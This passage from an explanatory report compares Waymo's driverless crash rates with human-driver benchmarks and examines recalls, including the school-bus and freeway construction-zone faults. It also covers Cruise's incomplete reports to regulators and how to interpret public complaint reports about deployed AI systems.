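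Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments about which crashes were reportable by looking for signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42% of those marked as possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Counting every possibly reportable crash against Waymo was therefore a cautious choice.

### How to build a human benchmark

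A benchmark for human drivers combines police crash records with government estimates of how far people drive. Waymo adjusts both in several ways for its own comparison, which it updates regularly.

Waymo adjusts the police figure for injury crashes to account for those that go unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag goes off. Some of those probably go unreported too, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo.

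Another adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 10% of their driving downtown. Their city average is 2.4. If a driverless taxi service does 60% of its driving downtown, people driving the same mix of streets would have 4.4 crashes per million miles. A service with a rate of 2.4 would match the city average, but it would have 45% fewer crashes than people would have on the same streets. Waymo weights its human benchmark by where its cars drive.

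Waymo can't yet adjust the human benchmark for time of day, because the government mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

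Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's reports count its own vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) mistakenly uses a crash rate when it calls 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles comparable to roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. It does warn that its incidents include near misses and come from many places, while its mileage covers only California.

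Waymo's benchmark is well built, but it covers only surface streets because the company's cars had driven too little on freeways for a statistical test. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on the state's freeways in November 2026 under a state order that cited an "imminent hazard", after what the company described as encounters with construction zones. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data don't count untouched vehicles either. If two drivers collide while swerving around a stalled Waymo, the crash isn't in the comparison. The comparison also omits dangerous driving that happens to harm nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

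### Waymo's results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports how many fewer crashes it had than the benchmark predicts, and the percentage difference. Together these give the approximate number of crashes on each side:

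| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |

The last row rests on only three crashes, so the interval is worth working through. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution: if a fleet has λ crashes on average over a given distance, the chance of exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. The top of the interval is the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

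e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 8.8.

The bottom of the range is about 0.6, the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends of the range by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, or 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes.

The 58 is an estimate, though this calculation treats it as exact. It would have to be more than six times too high for three crashes to be consistent with ordinary human driving.

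The count of three is less certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks it as unknown until it obtains the report. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's figures imply one serious crash in the Phoenix area, probably a fatal one in 2025, so the Scottsdale crash seems to be missing. Adding it would make the difference 93%, with an interval from 82% to 98%.

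The Machine Record describes three later cases. In July, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then crossed into the path of a Waymo. The September entry reports a crash involving a wrong-way SUV in Los Angeles, and the October entry reports one involving a speeding car in Atlanta, each with serious injuries to people in the other vehicle. If police confirm all of these, the total will be at least seven. Waymo reported in June that it was driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace, the expected number by then would be around 70, so the reduction would still be about 90%.

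Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies more by type of crash than by city. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The reduction is probably smaller for these crashes because a car can avoid hitting others by keeping to the speed limit and avoiding distraction, but has much less control over whether others hit it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and that difference could be due to chance.

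### Why the insurers found a smaller difference

Most of the gap between the IIHS result of 68% fewer crashes and Waymo's 82% comes from what the two figures count. The 68% covers every crash that people would report to the police, including many in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, shows the same pattern, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 85% fewer injury crashes.

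Waymo's analysis and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues both found that Waymo's injury crash rate was a little over 80% lower than the human rate. Waymo counts every alleged injury, however minor, and raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, which gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for people. Teoh and colleagues didn't adjust the human rate and instead excluded crashes they thought nobody would have reported, such as one where a person complained of pain but then drove away. Their rates are 0.28 and 1.49. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods make different assumptions about unreported crashes, but the studies aren't fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions.

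The city figures differ more:

| | All police-reportable crashes, IIHS (2021–2024) | Injury crashes, Waymo (to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 3% more | 84% fewer |

Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles in Austin by the end of 2024, and had two police-reportable crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 1.9. The 95% interval runs from 87% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many, so the study found no advantage but could not rule out a large one. By June 2026, the cars had driven 21 million miles there and had about 11 injury crashes, where human drivers would be expected to have 68.

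The two teams disagree about how dangerous human driving is in San Francisco. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its human injury benchmark for Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, identical to the IIHS figure. In Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is 1.69 and the IIHS figure is 1.73, but in San Francisco they are 4.56 and 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay where Waymo wasn't operating, while Waymo gave the most weight to the dense streets where its cars usually drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle but harder for outsiders to check, and the company's results depend heavily on it because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes.

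If the San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes is divided by about 3.6 to match the lower figure, the expected total falls from 58 to about 34. Waymo's three serious crashes would still be 91% fewer than expected, with an interval from 75% to 98%. The size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is uncertain, but its overall advantage doesn't depend on that benchmark.

Pooling the cities barely changed the IIHS team's result, though it could have misled them, as the raw totals did in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while human driving was spread more evenly between Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives 67% fewer crashes, compared with 68% when the cities are pooled.

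Some of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes from having fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer because it means severe impacts became rarer as well as injuries.

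Crash rates per mile don't account for the extra miles a taxi drives to reach its passenger, which a private car wouldn't drive. Based on Waymo's injury figures, total injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. That much extra driving seems unlikely for passengers who would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi. But for passengers who would have taken a train, the cars replace no driving, so any crash is an additional one.

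The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety features. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so a benchmark for them alone is hard to build. The effect of old cars is easier to test. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles. According to NBC Bay Area, Waymo had nine claims for property damage where human drivers would have faced 78, and two for bodily injury where they would have faced 26. When the comparison included only human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021, the reduction fell from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for bodily injury. Claims data also don't depend on what people tell the police, though they mostly reflect crashes for which somebody held the driver or company responsible.

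### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The rarer an event is, the further a fleet must drive before its record says much about it. Suppose that fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile. The chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/m.

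After m miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 3/m per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe.

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, and its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's report to the agency, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo was stopped in traffic when an SUV going at extreme speed hit the car behind it and pushed that car into the Waymo. Someone in one of the other vehicles died. The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to the report reproduced by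 Platform Aeronaut, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn right when a motorcyclist ran into its rear corner and fell into the road. A passing car hit the rider and drove off.

Both accounts come from Waymo, and the Waymo vehicle doesn't seem to have done anything wrong in either crash. Both crashes should still be counted, because the human benchmark includes blameless drivers, such as those hit while waiting at a light, and removing blameless crashes from only one side would bias the comparison. There can't be many more deaths in the data, because fatal crashes are classed as serious and there are only three serious crashes in all. A third death would be missing only if Waymo was still waiting for the police report.

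Waymo's cars have been involved in two fatal crashes, so the rule of three no longer applies, but the same method does. In Teoh and colleagues' records, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles of city driving off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's two are 67% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

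How many more miles a fleet needs depends on how safe its cars are. If their true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the human rate, about 290 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that their rate is lower. If the true rate is 50% lower, it takes about 900 million miles, and if it is 20% lower, about 6.5 billion. The distance also depends on luck, since a fleet with two fatal crashes needs about 286 million miles to show an improvement at the same level of confidence, and a fleet with three needs about 352 million.

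Another death occurred in August 2026, when a car in Dallas struck a man who was then either hit by a Waymo in the opposite lane or thrown against it (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash came after the June cut-off, and Dallas isn't one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison.

Researchers can draw conclusions about less severe crashes much sooner. Seven million miles were enough to show that injury crashes were less common than with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reported the first peer-reviewed, statistically significant result for serious injuries, at 56.7 million miles. A car that avoids most serious crashes will probably avoid many fatal ones too. That inference could fail if driverless cars had a rare fault that human drivers don't, such as failing to notice a person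 trapped under the car, because a drop in everyday collisions wouldn't reveal it.

### Has the fleet become safer?

Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they serve. That comparison does not show whether they have become safer with experience, which matters most for the idea that deployment improves safety. Waymo cites RAND modelling which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

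By October 2023, after 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, according to Kusano and colleagues. By June 2026 the cumulative rate had risen to 0.67. The benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, so the reduction relative to the benchmark fell only from 85% to 82%.

But the early rate of 0.41 crashes per million miles is based on only three crashes in 7.1 million miles. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 1.2, and the current rate is well inside that range. The early rate may have been low by chance, which would explain the apparent deterioration.

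The comparison has also changed because the service has expanded into more difficult areas, including Atlanta and several airports, and a larger share of dense city streets raises both the crash rate and the benchmark. Waymo also changed how it calculates the benchmark. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) show that it added location weighting to the published comparison in January 2025. In September 2025, according to later notes (Waymo, 2025), it replaced the combined figures for Phoenix and San Francisco with a blend of all its main cities. The rise from 2.80 to 3.77 therefore reflects both the improved calculation and more dangerous streets, and the published totals don't separate the two.

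A cumulative figure also responds slowly to changes in the crash rate, so comparing two releases gives a more up-to-date picture. Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected through March 2026 and 841 fewer through June. Working back from the percentages, the cars had about 27 injury crashes from April to June, where human drivers would have had 161. That is 83% fewer, about the same as before. If a bad software update had doubled the cars' injury-crash rate for those three months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

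Teoh and colleagues' yearly figures show the opposite trend from Waymo's totals. Police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The rate fell within both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a change in the mix of cities can't explain the drop. But with only 16 crashes in 2023, a drop this large could still be chance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* also finds a falling rate of incidents per autonomous mile, in data from several companies, but that trend could easily be chance too.

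Waymo could report more than anyone else on whether its cars are improving, because it knows which software was driving in each crash. It combines all versions in its published figures, arguing that separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. That was a good reason at seven million miles, but it is weaker now that the fleet drives 50 million miles in a quarter. At the benchmark rate, that distance would produce more than 150 injury crashes. Figures by quarter and city, all calculated the same way, would show whether the cars are improving, but not whether lessons from crashes caused the improvement, since better sensors or more simulated driving could have the same effect.

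### Companies that don't publish their mileage

These calculations are possible because Waymo publishes its miles, a list of the crashes it counted and a map of where its cars drive. Other companies release little or no mileage. Between 2021 and 2024, Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, had ten crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly reportable to the police. If its cars drove ten million miles in that time, its crash rate was about a quarter of the human rate. If they drove one million, it was two and a half times the human rate. The federal reports don't show which mileage is closer to the truth. Zoox also had a human driver on board in nearly all of these crashes, so even with the mileage, the crashes would show little about how its cars perform alone.

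Researchers can compare the types of crashes that companies have without knowing how many miles their cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports. If a company's cars are unusually good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its total than they do for human drivers. But these shares don't show how often a fleet crashes, because a fleet with three times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

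The same ambiguity affects severity. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would have reported 35% of the crashes at Cruise and 18% of those at Waymo. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, ended driverless service in October 2023. Its crashes may have been more severe, or it may have had fewer minor scrapes or reported fewer of them. Readers can't tell which from the crash descriptions, because nearly all contain redactions and companies have blacked out some entirely.

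The IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place, separately for cars with and without a human driver. Its president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the data now collected aren't good enough to track safety if driverless fleets grow much larger. Reading every crash description by hand was manageable for 977 incidents but won't be for a fleet several times the size, and a slow system matters most for the companies the public knows least about.

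## Accident investigations and recalls of driverless cars

A crash rate shows how often a fleet's cars crash, but not why. An investigation reconstructs one case step by step, including what the car detected and did, what people knew at the time, and how the company had prepared for such a situation. Engineers need this detail to repair a fault, although a single case can't show how common the fault is.

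Investigators can also examine events that harmed nobody and so appear in no crash statistics, such as a driverless car passing a stopped school bus. Both NHTSA and the NTSB investigate such events, but NHTSA can require a recall, while the NTSB can only make recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, says the NTSB's reports are valuable because they let other companies learn things that Waymo would otherwise keep secret. Koopman adds that the NTSB has rated several of NHTSA's responses to its recommendations unacceptable.

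### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no reports from Waymo. But Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

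Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the stop arm 19 times between 19 August and 14 November, according to Hoodline (2025). Atlanta's school system recorded far fewer violations, but Koopman notes that reports there depended on somebody seeing the car. The difference therefore doesn't show that Waymo drove worse in Austin.

Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in these events and found a cause in October, which the company explained in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had long had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking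 the bus and drove on. The feature had not caused this before the release, so testing only the feature or only the new prediction method could easily have missed the fault.

Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, and wrote to the Austin school district (Austin ISD) about the updates on 5 November. Austin ISD's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), says that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours, but Waymo refused.

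Those five violations don't necessarily show that the fix failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. But according to the district, Waymo had said that the updates were already in place, which was not yet true of every car.

The violations after 17 November are a better test of the fix. One happened on 1 December, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. That makes five violations in roughly five and a half school weeks, allowing for holidays. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week, there would have been about eight. Even if the fix had changed nothing, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five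 or fewer. Violations therefore continued after the fix, but the Austin figures can't show whether it reduced them.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office also asked Waymo, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had stopped driving during bus hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It said that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). Five days later it filed the recall notice, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

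A large part of the problem with ordinary recalls is that some owners never take their cars to a garage for the repair. Waymo owns its cars and had updated all of them more than three weeks before it filed the notice, so the only open question was whether the repair worked. In the notice, Waymo says that it validated the fix, but it gives no violation rates from before and after and doesn't mention the violation of 1 December.

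When violations are as frequent as they were in Austin, a regulator can test a fix quickly. If the fix changes nothing and violations continue at 1.5 a week, the chance of two school weeks without one is e^(−3), or about 5%. The regulator could require two school weeks without violations before accepting that the fix has had any effect, and a longer period before accepting that the problem is gone.

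### A remote assistant's mistake

The violation of 12 January 2026 shows why the November fix may have been incomplete. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account:

1. An empty Waymo on a four-lane road in Austin met a school bus coming the other way, which had stopped to pick up students. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it.
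2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

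The recall dealt with cars that drove on because their software calculated that they were blocking the bus. In this case, the car stopped correctly and sent a request for help, but the assistant gave a wrong answer. A count of violations would group these cases together, even though they need different repairs, since a better prediction method would not stop an assistant from misreading a video image.

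The assistant's mistake is only part of the explanation. *School Bus Fleet*, a trade magazine, ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agency still has to explain why the car needed help with a bus that had its lights flashing, what the assistant could see, and why one answer from the assistant was enough for the car to pass two extended stop arms. Waymo could retrain its assistants, give them a better view, or have the car wait whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm.

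NHTSA had asked about this risk six weeks earlier. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

Waymo had also looked for other causes. In December, the district lent it seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two of its cars with them to learn more about the buses' lighting patterns, according to School Transportation News. Tests in a parking lot can show whether a car recognises each type of bus, but they are less useful for finding out what happens when other drivers are passing the bus.

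### The regulator's second look

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the November 2025 fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that, according to the opening document, "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

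The school districts' published counts are too low to explain that majority. Austin recorded 19 violations before the rollout was complete and five in the two months after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six violations in Atlanta, and Education Week (2026) reports nine. Even if all nine came after the fix, adding Austin's five would bring the total to only 14 of the 33. NHTSA must therefore know of other incidents, either from later in 2026 or from places that school cameras didn't cover.

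The fix may also have reduced violations even if most of them came after it. For example, if there had been 20 violations in the ten school weeks before the fix and 30 in the thirty weeks after, the weekly rate would have halved. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per car would have fallen further. Publishing the dates of the incidents and the number of cars in service would let outsiders calculate the actual rates.

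Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If so, changes made after the recall may have fixed the problem that the recall's software update did not. But a car can break the law without being cited, especially where buses have no cameras, and schools were closed for part of that time. Austin's camera records since March would be a better check.

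Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after every car had the fix, and one did so after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. No car had struck a child in the Austin incidents as of March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but federal agencies are investigating that crash separately. Neither agency has said why the school bus violations continued. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in early 2027 at the soonest.

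The cause of the problem is also less certain than the recall notice suggests. Waymo dates the first known case of the faulty behaviour to 22 September 2025, but Austin's count of violations starts in August and Atlanta's in May, before the release that Waymo blames. Any violations before that release must have had another cause. If the August release did cause most of the violations, then millions of safe miles with earlier software did not predict them. Koopman argues that this would weaken safety claims based on total mileage.

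### Are human drivers any better?

*School Bus Fleet* reports that Austin's cameras recorded thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year and that human drivers committed the vast majority. This is expected, because people drive nearly all the cars. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, Waymo said in December 2025 that its updates had made it better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

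Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus and how often each passes it illegally. Suppose Waymo's cars committed 0.5% of the violations that the cameras recorded. If they also made up 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they passed illegally about as often as human drivers did. If they made up 1%, they did so about half as often, and if they made up 0.05%, about ten times as often. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which would help establish Waymo's rate. To establish the rate for human drivers, the district could use its cameras to count those who stop as well as those who don't.

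The comparison should also match the type of road. On the wide, undivided road where the January incident happened, five human drivers passed the bus during one stop. Drivers on a narrow street have less room to pass and may notice the bus more easily. Waymo's cars would look unfairly bad if they met a larger share of their buses on wide roads than human drivers did.

Even a favourable comparison with people wouldn't show that the recall worked. That depends on whether Waymo's own rate fell after the fix.

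### What Cruise didn't tell regulators

The Austin district could check Waymo's assurances against its own video. Regulators depended much more on what Cruise told them after one of its driverless taxis hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had first hit her as she crossed the street and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

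Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side collision, but the software was no longer tracking the woman, who was under the car.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show what happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and the staff did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of it from another agency.

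The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

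An account that left out the dragging made the crash look like bad luck caused by a human driver, and regulators would have had little reason to ask for a repair. A complete account of this one crash was enough to find the fault, which would have been slow to show up in statistics. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar failure with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

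Companies have a reason to say as little as possible when their permits are at stake. The penalties against Cruise give them a reason to be open, but only if they expect regulators to find out what they withheld. Regulators are more likely to find out when there are records that companies don't control, such as the video from Austin's school buses.

### One update for every car

A software update can spread a lesson across a fleet much faster than human drivers can learn it individually. Waymo's school-bus fix reached 3,067 cars in 12 days. Enforcement can help human drivers learn, and Koopman cites a figure from Austin that only 2% of drivers caught by the bus cameras are caught again. He also argues that a person who broke the school-bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence.

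That comparison is harsh on Waymo because its cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, about as far as an average American would drive in 1,500 years. But a company that can update every car at once should be able to prevent repeat offences better than the police can.

A mistake can spread just as fast, or appear in many cars that share the same software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, it had updated all the recalled vehicles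 in driverless use.

Clusters like these also affect the crash statistics. The confidence intervals for Waymo's crash rates assume that crashes are independent. If one fault can cause several crashes on the same day, those intervals are too narrow.

The June repair also seems to have been incomplete. When California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November, it said that three cars had separately entered construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions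 or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 cars, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways prevents the fault while the company looks for a remedy, even if no one knows the cause. Pausing service during school-bus hours would have done the same in Austin. Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service each school day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile.

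Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a bad one, but leaves known faults in some cars for longer. If Waymo chose at random which cars received a fix first, it would also have a comparison group, as Penda did in Kenya. Twelve days would be too short to learn much from Austin's violations alone, but data on how cars across the whole fleet behave near buses might be enough.

Waymo's recall over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers is the best example of one that appears to have worked. NHTSA began investigating these collisions and other unexpected behaviour by Waymo's cars in May 2024. Waymo updated its software later that year and recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025. NHTSA closed the inquiry that July. The closure means that the regulator saw no need for further action, but a measured fall in barrier collisions per mile would be stronger evidence. In the school-bus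 inquiry, NHTSA has asked for the exact software version involved in each incident, so it may be able to compare incidents before and after software changes.

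## Reports from staff, patients and the public

NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry after a news story about one car in Atlanta. Reports from individuals such as bystanders, nurses and benefit claimants often reveal faults that nobody had thought to measure. These reports can't show how common a fault is, because some people who experience it never report it, and often nobody knows how many people used the system without trouble.

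### What 40 reports can mean

Suppose a city puts an AI assistant on its housing website and receives 40 complaints about bad answers from native English speakers and 20 from everyone else. The assistant seems to serve native speakers worse. But the number of complaints is the product of three things:

complaints = users × share who get a bad answer × share of those who complain.

The same 40 and 20 complaints fit very different situations (native speakers first in each column):

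| | Users | Share who complain after a bad answer | People given bad answers | Rate of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups alike in size and readiness to complain | 1,000 and 1,000 | 20% and 20% | 200 and 100 | 20% and 10% |
| More native speakers use it | 4,000 and 1,000 | 20% and 20% | 200 and 100 | 5% and 10% |
| Native speakers complain more readily | 1,000 and 1,000 | 40% and 10% | 100 and 200 | 10% and 20% |

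In the first row, native speakers get bad answers twice as often as the others, and in the other two rows half as often. The city can probably estimate how many people in each group use the assistant. Readiness to complain is much harder to measure, but a rough limit on it helps. If the groups are the same size, the ranking would reverse only if native speakers were more than twice as ready to complain as the others. If the city is confident that they are at most 1.5 times as ready, it can conclude that they get bad answers at least a third more often.

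The calculation also assumes that every complaint is justified. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system in Nashville that plays the part of emergency callers and grades trainees on how they respond. Trainees could report errors in the grading, but in 28% of those reports the recordings and logs showed that the trainee had made the mistake. One trainee received no credit for verifying an address after asking the caller for it without checking the spelling or the cross-streets. Quality staff now review each report before developers act on it. Without that review, developers might have made the grading too lenient in response to mistaken reports.

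### A proposal for pooling reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standing system for collecting such reports about a particular AI product. Anyone affected by the product could report a bad experience, including people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to write notes. The organisation running the system would pool the reports and look for patterns, having decided in advance which ones would make it act.

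What can be done about a report depends heavily on which organisation receives it. A developer can check its own usage records and withdraw a faulty update the same day, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. A hospital that buys the product can change how staff use it and press the supplier to fix it. An outside body such as a charity can't see the records or control the product, so it has to rely on publicity or legal action.

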